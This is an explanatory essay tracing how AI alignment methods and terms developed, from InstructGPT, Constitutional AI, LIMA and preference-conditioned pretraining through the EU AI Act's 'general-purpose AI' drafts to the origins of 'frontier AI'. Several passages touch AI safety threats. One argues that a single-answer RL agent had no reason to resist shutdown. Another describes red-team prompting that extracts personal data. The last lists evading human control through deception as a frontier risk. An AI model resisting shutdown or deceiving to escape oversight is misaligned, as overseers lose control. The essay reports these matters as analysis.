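Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it was after the demonstrations, and z is a passage from the pretraining data. The β term penalises answers that are very unlikely under the earlier model, which makes it harder for the model in training to exploit mistakes in the reward model. The γ term continues a little pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added it because without it the model got worse at translation and at several tests of reading comprehension, a kind of decline they called an "alignment tax".

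This training was reinforcement learning, but it produced a very limited kind of agent. Each episode ended after one answer, so there were no later rewards that a shutdown could take away, and the old argument that an agent would resist shutdown did not apply.

### What the extra training achieved and cost

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters. The figure was 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples. The contractors even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

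The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased. InstructGPT was better aligned with its users' requests, including harmful ones, which is roughly what one would expect given that the contractors had put helpfulness to the user first during training.

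Ouyang and colleagues reported computing use in petaflop/s-days, each equal to the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. Together, the two later steps used 1.8% as much computing as pretraining. The figures exclude the contractors' pay, but they explain why Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones, at least for OpenAI's customers.

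"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) says that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training data as well as on the fine-tuning data and the method. It suggests combining its approach with filtering of the pretraining data. But it then discusses at length whose preferences the fine-tuning data contained. The contractors who supplied them, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

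### Written principles in place of labels

Contractors at Anthropic had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so the assistant trained on their feedback often refused to discuss controversial questions. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human labels for harmlessness with around ten written principles.

The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the assistant to criticise its answer under one of the principles, and prompt it again to write a revision, which warns that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this with principles drawn at random, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

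A second phase followed InstructGPT's procedure, except that a model compared the answers for harmlessness. It received two answers and a principle, and chose the answer that fitted the principle better. People still compared answers for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels for harm.

Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitutional" partly because they could specify the training with a short list of principles. They also wanted to emphasise that developers can't avoid choosing some principles, even if those principles stay hidden. The name thus points to a document, and to the company that wrote it, as the source of the model's behaviour.

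A principle that forbids "toxic" or "dangerous" content is of little use if the model can't recognise such content. Bai and colleagues tested this ability on 438 pairs of answers. Large language models that reasoned step by step came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The model therefore probably learned much of what counts as harmful during pretraining, and the constitution specified when to apply that knowledge.

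### Capability first, values later

The assumption behind this work was that pretraining gives a model its capabilities and later training gives it its values. An early version appeared in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), which described the InstructGPT process as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had. OpenAI reasoned that the process could teach the model only a limited amount that was new, because it used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data.

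If so little training can't add many abilities, it is not obvious why it should be enough to add values, as the other half of the assumption holds. Values may be simpler than abilities. Or later training may mostly select among behaviors the model has already learned, in which case pretraining is a source of values too.

By March 2023 alignment had a fixed place in the training sequence, after pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues had called their training fine-tuning, but the abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a "post-training alignment process". OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement published with it, explained that the model's capabilities "seem to come primarily from the pre-training process" and that the steering came from post-training. In October 2024 OpenAI said more bluntly, in an explainer on its technology, that pretraining teaches a model "intelligence"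 and post-training aligns it to human values and preferences.

GPT-4's test results supported this division. Learning from human feedback did not improve its exam scores. On a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before post-training but much better afterward.

The same announcement, however, reported that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave with 80% confidence tended to be right about 80% of the time. Post-training made the calibration worse. Askell and colleagues had included calibration in their definition of honesty, so by that definition the post-training "alignment process" had removed some of the alignment that pretraining had produced. OpenAI also listed filtering pretraining data among its efforts to make GPT-4 safer, so its safety work was not limited to post-training.

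### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023) proposed an extreme division of labour between pretraining and alignment. Under its "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

They tested this on LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model whose weights Meta had released to researchers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories. They wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They used no reinforcement learning and no preference data.

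People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also beat the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

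To an engineer, this result suggests that alignment is an inexpensive last step, but it also suggests that a model's behaviour originates largely in pretraining. If a thousand examples only select one way of responding from the many a model has already learned, then pretraining produced that way of responding and all the others that a different thousand examples might have brought out. Zhou and colleagues drew this conclusion for knowledge and capabilities, and stressed the power of pretraining relative to large-scale instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but they didn't extend it to values.

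Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 training examples involved toxic or malevolent requests, far too few to teach a model which requests are harmful. In a small safety test, the model nonetheless responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, so it probably relied on distinctions it had picked up in pretraining. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. Thirty prompts are too few to settle much, but the result hardly supports treating safety as a matter of format.

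Later critics thought the hypothesis went beyond its evidence. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that such experiments show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) pointed out that supporters had measured different things: how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to change, or how much a prompt can do alone. It also criticised terms such as "capabilities" and "formats" as vague. This vagueness is a serious problem for safety, because one could describe a refusal to help a burglar as either a format or a value.

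### The base model as a simulator

In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, a pseudonymous researcher called janus had published a different account of the base model. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* places the idea in the context of debates in the 2010s about whether an agent, an oracle or some other design would be safest. Janus argued that GPT is none of these.

On this account a base model is a simulator, and the characters in the text it produces are things it simulates. It can continue a villain's speech or a hero's reply, depending on the text it is given. The characters can have goals, but these are not the model's goals, much as people's goals are not goals of the laws of physics. Asking whether GPT is an agent confuses the simulator with the characters it simulates.

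The argument is based on how pretraining works. The model predicts text that somebody else has already written, and its training does not depend on the consequences of its output. It therefore has no incentive to make future text easier to predict, whereas a system trained to maximise later rewards has an incentive to influence what comes next.

Janus also claimed that the word "agent" had helped people imagine what a very powerful agent would do, but that no comparable word existed for a very powerful predictor. Janus thought this was one reason so few people had considered where such models might lead, and meant "simulator" to fill the gap. The word leads readers to ask which characters the pretraining text contains and which of them a prompt or later training brings out. The persona selection model, a later theory of AI assistants, addresses much the same questions.

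Janus relied on long experience with GPT-3 and on conceptual argument, not on controlled experiments. The idea that a prompt selects a persona did not depend on the new name. Askell and colleagues had written something similar nine months earlier, in a paper that also recommended training on preferences.

Most people never saw what janus was describing. ChatGPT showed them a single character, the assistant, and Astral Codex Ten remarked that it hid the alien nature of the underlying model better than its predecessors had. Base models were also hard to use. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, an introduction to janus's writings, recalls that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program than when it asked for a sorted list. Users had to write a document that the useful answer would naturally complete, and few customers would pay for that.

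### Preferences during pretraining

In February 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested whether building human preferences into pretraining worked better than letting a model learn unwanted behavior and then training it away.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" examined three kinds of unwanted output: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and Python code that breaks a standard style guide. For each, an automatic scorer rated the training text piece by piece. The paper then compared ordinary pretraining with five ways of using the ratings, including discarding badly rated documents.

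Conditional training was the most successful method overall. The researchers placed a "good" marker before every sentence or line of code that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model to predict the marked text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker first. This let the model learn from the bad text without learning to produce it by default. Filtering also reduced unwanted output, but in two of the three tasks it reduced the model's general ability more than conditional training did.

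Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the model's output to 0.0011, about a thirteenth of the 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. Models trained this way to avoid toxic text or personal information did as well as or slightly better than ordinary models on standard language tests.

The most relevant comparison here is between using feedback throughout pretraining and adding it later. Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining and used the feedback only for the remainder. The final score for personal information was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback for the second half and 0.0023 with feedback for the last tenth. When they searched for prompts that would make the models leak personal information, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to leak as much as a fine-tuned model did after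 one.

The models that received feedback earlier also received more of it, so these results don't quite show that early feedback is better than late feedback. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that alignment was closely tied to the quantity of feedback. But even a tenth of the training budget was much more than usual at the time, when fine-tuning typically took less than 2%, so an ordinary developer would probably have seen a larger gap.

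It is less clear whether the method would work for the values Askell and colleagues had in mind. The models had 124 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. The "human preferences" came from automatic scorers for faults that are fairly easy to detect in a single sentence, whereas dishonesty often isn't. The researchers also compared their method only with supervised fine-tuning, because their attempts at reinforcement learning had not produced competitive results.

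### Explanations that need no name

Researchers had practical reasons to focus on post-training, but the names may also have encouraged it. "Pretraining" sounds like preparation, and once "alignment" meant a stage of training, it became awkward to ask how aligned a model was before that stage began.

InstructGPT's last training step used about 1/61 of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. A team could therefore try ten reward models with less than a fifth of the compute needed to pretrain one new base model. Anthropic had another reason to want quick experiments, because Bai and colleagues hoped to change a model's objective without collecting new human labels each time.

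Access to models also favoured work on post-training. For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues could download a model with 65 billion parameters and change its behaviour with a thousand examples. Korbak and colleagues, who studied pretraining, had to train every model from scratch, and their models were about 500 times smaller. A company deciding what to do with a large commercial model would naturally find the LIMA result more relevant, even if pretraining mattered more.

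Post-training also produced models that OpenAI could sell. The company had offered InstructGPT models to customers for over a year before making them the default in January 2022, and it described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. Alternatives to post-training had known drawbacks. Earlier studies had found that filtering toxic text out of the training data could make a model less capable and worse at representing minority groups, and Korbak and colleagues cited this as a reason to keep such text.

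These explanations are enough to explain most of what happened, and the terms researchers used only loosely fit the idea that vocabulary shaped their work. Korbak and colleagues used the term "pretraining" throughout and still chose to intervene at that stage. But they treated alignment as a measurable property of a model, as Askell and colleagues had, and not as a stage of training. If any word narrowed where researchers looked, "alignment" is a better candidate than "pretraining".

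Evidence from organisations that could afford to experiment with pretraining would help to show whether price or vocabulary did more to keep alignment work focused on post-training. If price was the main obstacle, these organisations should have intervened in pretraining, and some did. OpenAI filtered GPT-4's pretraining data, and Korbak and colleagues noted that Google had obtained good results on toxicity by adding markers to only a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data. Evidence is missing on how much effort each company put into this compared with post-training.

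It would also help to know whether attention moved when costs fell but the words stayed the same, for instance after developers began to release checkpoints from every stage. Counts of papers could show when attention moved. An experiment would test the effect of vocabulary more directly. Researchers would all read the same account of a misbehaving model and divide a fixed budget between the stages of training, with work on each stage priced the same. Half would read that the model went through "pretraining" and then "alignment", and the other half that it went through a "first" and a "second" stage of training. If the vocabulary affects their choices, the first group would give the later stage a larger share of the budget.

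## "General-purpose AI" in European law, 2021 to 2024

OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3 when the European Union began to write a law on AI. Over the next three years, EU legislators first exempted such systems from the law and then regulated them, but used almost the same name for them throughout, "general purpose AI". This makes the drafts a better test than most of how much a name can influence regulation.

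### A law organised by use

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, in a draft that sorted AI systems by their use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four classes. The Act would ban a few uses, such as social scoring, put strict requirements on high-risk uses, require some disclosure for limited-risk uses, and leave everything else alone. Screening job applicants could be high-risk, while filtering spam would not be. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of applications would count as high-risk, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the final deal. The low figure was meant to reassure critics who feared overregulation.

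A system's class depended on its "intended purpose", which the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022) defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Officials could find this purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This worked well for most AI at the time. Gstrein and colleagues describe an older generation of models that each needed their own labelled data for a single task. One such model, whose purpose was easy to state, detected brain tumours in scans from one medical centre but did much worse on similar scans from another.

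GPT-3 could not be assigned to a risk class because it had no specific purpose. Its developer could truthfully say only that it continued text. One customer used it to build AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, and players found prompts that let them use GPT-3's other abilities through the game. Another customer could have used it to build a tool for ranking job applicants.

The Commission did mention such models in a recital (an explanatory passage that imposes no duties of its own). It listed "pre-trained models and data" alongside software tools and components, and wrote that their suppliers "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the firms that used them. It thus treated a pretrained model as one more part that somebody else would build into a product. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models and expected a firm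 building a high-risk system to get the information it needed from its suppliers. This explanation is simpler than blaming the word "pretrained", as the Stanford group might have done.

### Slovenia's exemption

After the Commission proposes a law, the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments meet, each prepare their own version. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and the country holding it drafts the Council's compromise texts.

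The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text*, drafted by Slovenia and dated 29 November 2021, added a new title on "general purpose AI systems". Recital 70a described these as systems able to perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering and translation, and stated that they "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Under Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would therefore not by itself make the system subject to the Act. A company that supplied or used the system for a regulated purpose, or built it into a regulated product, would legally become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

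Commentators describe this step differently. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* treated it as excluding all general-purpose systems from the law. Risto Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, calls it the first hint of a gap in the Act's use-based structure. Uuk heads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that pressed for rules on general-purpose AI, so his history of the Act is a participant's account. The text is closer to an exclusion, though a narrower one than Brussels Privacy Hub suggested. A developer that only sold a general model was exempt, but one that marketed the model for screening job applicants was not.

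The presidency gave its reason a week earlier, in the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021). Another firm might integrate general-purpose technology into its own system, leaving the original provider with little or no influence over whether that system complied. This argument is fair for duties that depend on use, since the developer of a language model can't check whether a recruiter reads the applications that the software ranks last. The argument is much less convincing for flaws that come from training, because the developer can inspect the training data and the recruiter can't.

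### France keeps the name and reverses the rule

Less than six months later, on 13 May 2022, the French presidency replaced Article 52a. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022) used the same name and almost the same list of example functions, but general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" now had to meet requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, information for users, accuracy and security. It left out the requirements on record-keeping and human oversight, presumably because those depend most on the eventual use.

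General-purpose systems had no specific purpose, so the French drafters wrote that, for these systems, any mention of the intended purpose "shall be understood as referring to possible use". The Slovenian drafters had read "general purpose" as "no particular purpose" and concluded that the systems belonged in no risk class. The French drafters instead read it as "any purpose at all" and assigned the systems duties from the strictest class they might end up in.

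The duties applied even if the provider sold the system "as a pre-trained model" for the customer to fine-tune, so a provider couldn't avoid them by arguing that its product was unfinished. It could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt.

The Czech presidency then prepared the Council's final negotiating position, which ministers adopted on 6 December 2022. All the high-risk requirements would now apply to general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, but only after the Commission had adopted a further legal act to "specify and adapt" them, due within 18 months of the law's entry into force. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* interprets the delay as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were diverging. The exception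 for providers that ruled out high-risk uses remained.

The Council's definition was also very broad. It covered any system that its provider intended "to perform generally applicable functions", such as image recognition. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, warned that it might even include linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. They cite a survey in which 45% of European start-ups said their products were general-purpose AI systems under the draft definition, and another 13% weren't sure.

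Uuk and colleagues compared four ways to narrow the category: how many distinct tasks a system can do, how well it does them, how easily it learns new ones, and whether it develops abilities that nobody trained it for. Each has problems. Counting tasks requires a list, and one American list of occupational tasks has 19,500 entries, including separate ones for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them. A count alone would also include a crude autocomplete program, which can in theory write a complex report, though badly. Developers may not discover a model's abilities until after they have trained it.

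### Parliament's "foundation model" and the final deal

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. It kept a definition of general-purpose AI systems but added a separate one for "foundation models", the Stanford group's term, and proposed new duties for their developers. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks from their models to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would have to involve independent experts and document the risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate content would also have to prevent illegal output and publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had trained on.

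None of this depended on whether a customer might put the model to a high-risk use. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, said the aim was to look at the whole chain of suppliers. Gstrein and colleagues report that developers could then deal with a problem such as language bias early, whatever the final application. Stanford's researchers had made much the same argument for the word "foundation".

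The Commission, Parliament and Council then negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. In October 2023 a presidency note from the Council of the EU still listed foundation models among the open topics, with no concrete drafting proposals. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's position. By December the negotiators were working from a *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), whose title includes both "models" and "systems". They reached a deal on 8 December after a session of about 36 hours.

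The final Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one with "significant generality" that can carry out many "distinct tasks" competently. A general-purpose AI system is one based on such a model. The Act has no category called "foundation model". All providers of general-purpose AI models have some duties, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" have more.

The table uses the same example for all six texts. A developer sells a general language model, and a software firm turns it into a tool for screening job applicants.

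| Text | Name | What the model's developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission draft, April 2021 | "pre-trained models", among other components | Should cooperate with the software firm |
| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | "general purpose AI system" | Has no duties as such, but should cooperate |
| French presidency, May 2022 | "general purpose AI system" | Must meet most high-risk requirements, unless it is a small or medium-sized firm or has ruled out high-risk uses |
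| Council position, December 2022 | "general purpose AI system" | Must meet adapted high-risk requirements once the Commission has specified them, unless it has ruled out all high-risk uses |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | "foundation model" | Must reduce foreseeable risks, whatever the software firm does |
| Final Act, 2024 | "general-purpose AI model" | Must document the model, inform the software firm, have a copyright policy and summarise its training content, with further duties if the model carries systemic risk |

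The second and third rows are the strongest evidence in this history about the effect of names. The Slovenian presidency exempted the systems and the French presidency regulated them, though both used the same name and almost the same examples, so the name can't have decided whether the systems were regulated. It may still have had a weaker effect. In a law organised by purpose, calling something "general purpose" marks it as an exception, and both presidencies gave it a title of its own.

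### ChatGPT, warnings and lobbying

Legislators first included general-purpose systems in drafts of the law before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. National representatives had unanimously approved the Council's text on 18 November, twelve days before the release, and the French draft was six months older still. ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January, is commonly said to have taken the legislators by surprise, but it can't explain why they first included these systems.

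The release of ChatGPT probably helps to explain why the rules then became stricter. Parliament was working more slowly than the Council, so it could still take ChatGPT into account. Parliament imposed duties on foundation models whatever their use, while the Council would have let a developer avoid its duties by adding a sentence to its instructions. But Parliament was also pushing for stronger protection of fundamental rights throughout the Act, so it might have gone further than the Council anyway.

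Uuk recalls that the first warnings came in August 2021, when the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation. That was three months before Article 52a brought the name into the draft law. Uuk helped shape the final provisions and has some reason to stress foresight, but the Council's documents confirm the order of its drafts. They also show that the Council first responded with an exemption, so noticing the gap didn't settle what to do about it.

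Business groups objected to the new duties. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, argued in a statement on the Council's position that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". It warned that Europe would lose access to systems that used such AI in high-risk areas, and called for an impact assessment. The Council's text did promise a detailed one before any duties took effect.

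BusinessEurope had a point that if risk comes from use, it is odd to regulate a model before anyone has used it. But *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that some risks aren't confined to one use, and that adding a class for them extends the risk-based approach without abandoning it. This is a good defence of the stricter duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. It works less well for the basic duties, which apply to every general-purpose model however little risk it poses. Those are easier to defend as a way of getting information to the firms that build on the model.

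Civil society groups also got some of what they wanted. During the trilogues, the Future of Life Institute recommended that the category of general-purpose AI include foundation models and generative AI, and the final Act has a single category for all of them. The Act's phrase "distinct tasks" also appears in a definition that Gutierrez and colleagues proposed in 2022. These similarities don't prove influence, because the Council had been using "general purpose" for two years by the time of the trilogues, and keeping a term that is already in the draft is often the easiest compromise.

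### Why the generic name won

The legislators left no account of their choice as full as the Stanford group's, so their reasons must partly be inferred. One seems to be that the Act already sorted systems by purpose, and "general-purpose" directly conveys why some of them don't fit. The metaphor in "foundation model" would have needed more explanation in a legal text.

A name based on what a model can do is also likely to last longer than one based on how developers make it. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues compared the terms in the Commission, Council and Parliament versions before the final deal, in a journal article listed in the publications repository of the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They concluded that even "foundation model" would be best defined by general-purpose capabilities, as measured by standardised evaluations. They saw little need to define generative AI separately,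 because definitions of an AI system that list "content" among the outputs already cover it. They added that some generative AI doesn't use a foundation model.

The final definition takes a similar approach. It mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which recalls the Stanford definition. The words "including where" make this training method only an example, so a model made in another way can still count. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may have been the deciding factor for legislators, but also expect the definition to need more interpretation.

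Stanford's researchers had rejected the name "general-purpose model" because it didn't convey that the model was unfinished. The legislators put that idea in the definition instead, which covers models that others can integrate into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". Anyone who reads the definition can therefore see that the model is both general-purpose and unfinished, whichever name is used.

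### From "system" to "model"

The change from "system" to "model" had clearer consequences than the choice of adjective. While the drafts regulated only systems, the list of risks was essentially a list of uses, such as recruitment. Once the Act also regulated models, it could cover risks not tied to a particular use. Uuk gives the examples of large-scale cyberattacks and chemical or biological threats, which no provider would name as an intended purpose.

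The legal category for such dangers is "systemic risk". Under the December 2023 deal, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* summarises it, a risk counted only if it was specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also had to have a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach. Finally, it had to involve actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm had to be capable of spreading at scale along the chain of suppliers and users. The law presumes that a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute has high-impact capabilities, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception.

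The words "specific to" may exclude many risks from the category of systemic risk. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 lists bias and privacy problems along with weapons and cybersecurity, but much smaller models can be biased too. If thousands of employers relied on tools built from one modest, biased model, the tools could all inherit its bias. The name "foundation model" was meant to draw attention to this kind of flaw, yet such a flaw might not qualify as a systemic risk because it doesn't come from unusually advanced capabilities. However, the Act's recitals include fairness among the factors that influence systemic risk, and the Commission can consider how many business users a model has. How narrow the category is will depend on how the Commission and the courts interpret it.

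The new boundary also leaves out models built for a single task. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that their training data can be just as biased. But the Act's documentation duties for models apply only to general-purpose ones. A firm that buys a single-task model for a high-risk system still has to get the information it needs through a contract.

For general-purpose AI, the Act now divides responsibility among three parties. The model's provider has to document the model and pass information on. The provider of a system built on the model has to meet the high-risk requirements if the system's purpose is high-risk. The deployer, usually an organisation that uses the system in its work, is responsible for that use. A firm that modifies a model heavily enough can become a model provider itself.

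The division between systems and models extends to enforcement. In a note for the fifth trilogue, the Council of the EU's presidency explained that national authorities would supervise AI systems, while the new rules for models called for more central oversight by a new AI Office. Whether something is called a "system" or a "model" therefore affects which officials look for problems and where they look. National inspectors start from what somebody is doing with a system, whereas officials at the AI Office start from a model's capabilities.

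### Objections to the legal vocabulary

Koivisto, Koulu and Larsson (2024), in *User accounts*, object to the way technical concepts enter European law. Established terms of public law have settled meanings and carry assumptions about the relationship between the state and its citizens. A term borrowed from technology loses its original context and has no such history in law, so it is harder to predict how courts will read it. Koivisto and colleagues also note that the design of digital technology isn't subject to the same democratic controls as the use of public power.

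Koivisto and colleagues give the examples of "user" and its replacement, "deployer". In ordinary speech, the user of a program is the person at the screen, but in the Council's 2022 text it is the person or body under whose authority the system operates, such as a public agency. The citizen whose benefit claim the agency's software assesses is neither a user nor a deployer, and they argue that citizens are mostly missing from these legal concepts. They don't discuss general-purpose AI, but phrases such as "self-supervision at scale" seem open to the same objection.

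The term "general-purpose AI" spread mostly from law into wider use. Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, calls it a legal construct with little or no earlier presence in research, and Uuk and colleagues say that people rarely used it before work on the Act began. Others may therefore take it to mean something else. Khutsishvili describes a talk in which Stuart Russell, the textbook author, used it for a model, not yet built, that could quickly learn high-quality behaviour in any task environment. That meaning is closer to artificial general intelligence, which MediaLaws' *Paving the path towards general purpose AI systems regulation* warns readers not to confuse with general-purpose AI.

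Khutsishvili's larger complaint is that the definitions make an unsettled field look settled. She argues that the Act treats systemic risk as a technical property of the model and neglects the institutions and circumstances in which people use it. The passage she quotes only partly supports her, because it lists misuse, access to tools and release strategies as influences on systemic risk, and none of these is a property of the model alone. But the resulting duties fall on the model's provider, which will naturally concentrate on what it can test before release.

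The legislators' vocabulary also has advantages. Gstrein and colleagues point out that the Act's definitions came from a democratic procedure with wide consultation, unlike definitions that technologists or companies choose for themselves. The Commission can also adjust the thresholds and criteria for systemic risk as the technology changes. This partly addresses the worry about rigid categories, though only the legislators can change the definition of a general-purpose model.

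### What applies in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators hurried the change through to move the deadlines for high-risk systems before the original date, 2 August 2026, arrived. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment also gives the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

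The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Uuk explains that the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order their removal from the market and fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

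*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists what changed on 2 December 2026. Two new prohibitions took effect. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text, including general-purpose systems, must now follow the transparency rules for such content even if their systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. The obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex apply from 2 December 2027.

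A company that releases a new general-purpose model in December 2026 therefore has to document it from the start. A firm that turns the model into a tool for screening job applicants has another year before the high-risk requirements apply, although the Commission originally wrote the law to regulate such tools.

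## "Frontier AI" in research and policy, 2023 to 2026

While European legislators were arguing over "general-purpose AI", researchers, companies and the British government adopted the phrase "frontier AI". Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, traced its history in *Frontier AI* (Making Science Public, October 2023). The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for the phrase, but it defined the adjective "frontier" as pioneering or at the cutting edge. Its earliest example, from 1955, is about guided missiles, but the writer's point is that the technology was new.

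Nerlich then searched the news database Nexis from 2006 onwards. Many hits were only about AI as the next or final frontier of something. The phrase "frontier AI" began to appear around 2018, quite often in Chinese sources and with a fairly neutral meaning. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that Wan Gang, China's science minister, wanted to train experts to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". Wan did mention privacy, employment and national security, but as challenges that AI in general might bring.

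A search of Scopus, a database of academic articles, found only nine articles that used "frontier AI". The earliest, from 2019, was by Chinese authors who wanted ethical rules for its use in medicine. Three more articles used "frontier artificial intelligence", and the first of those, on finance, counted expert systems, which were already decades old, among the frontier technologies.

Nine is probably an underestimate, because people who work on advanced AI often publish in preprints and company reports, which a search of journals can miss. Nerlich also noted that the Chinese uses needed more research. But her searches do show that nobody invented the phrase in 2023 to describe a danger.

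### How danger entered the definition

Twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023 (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to create "severe risks to public safety". Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

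The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" defined frontier models as those that "could" have dangerous capabilities, because most of the precautions it proposed have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. A definition limited to models with proven dangerous capabilities would apply too late. The paper said that the models then in use did not yet seem to have such capabilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. It suggested the amount of compute used in training as a first way to identify frontier models.

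The phrase now had two meanings. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks, recommended "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given time. In that sense, GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and would stop being one once a much more powerful model came out. Under the white paper's definition, a model that can help somebody make a pathogen remains a frontier model even when it is several years old and far from the best. The difference matters because older models tend to be available to more people.

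Anderljung and colleagues also excluded dangerous models that did only one thing, because these were not foundation models. One example was a drug-discovery system that researchers had set to look for toxic molecules. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues preferred to leave such cases to more targeted laws, partly because somebody who deliberately builds a system to find toxic molecules is easier to hold liable than somebody whose chatbot turns out to be capable of chemistry. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it for a broader class.

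### Three problems for regulators

The white paper mainly argued that frontier models are hard to regulate for three reasons, which it called the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem.

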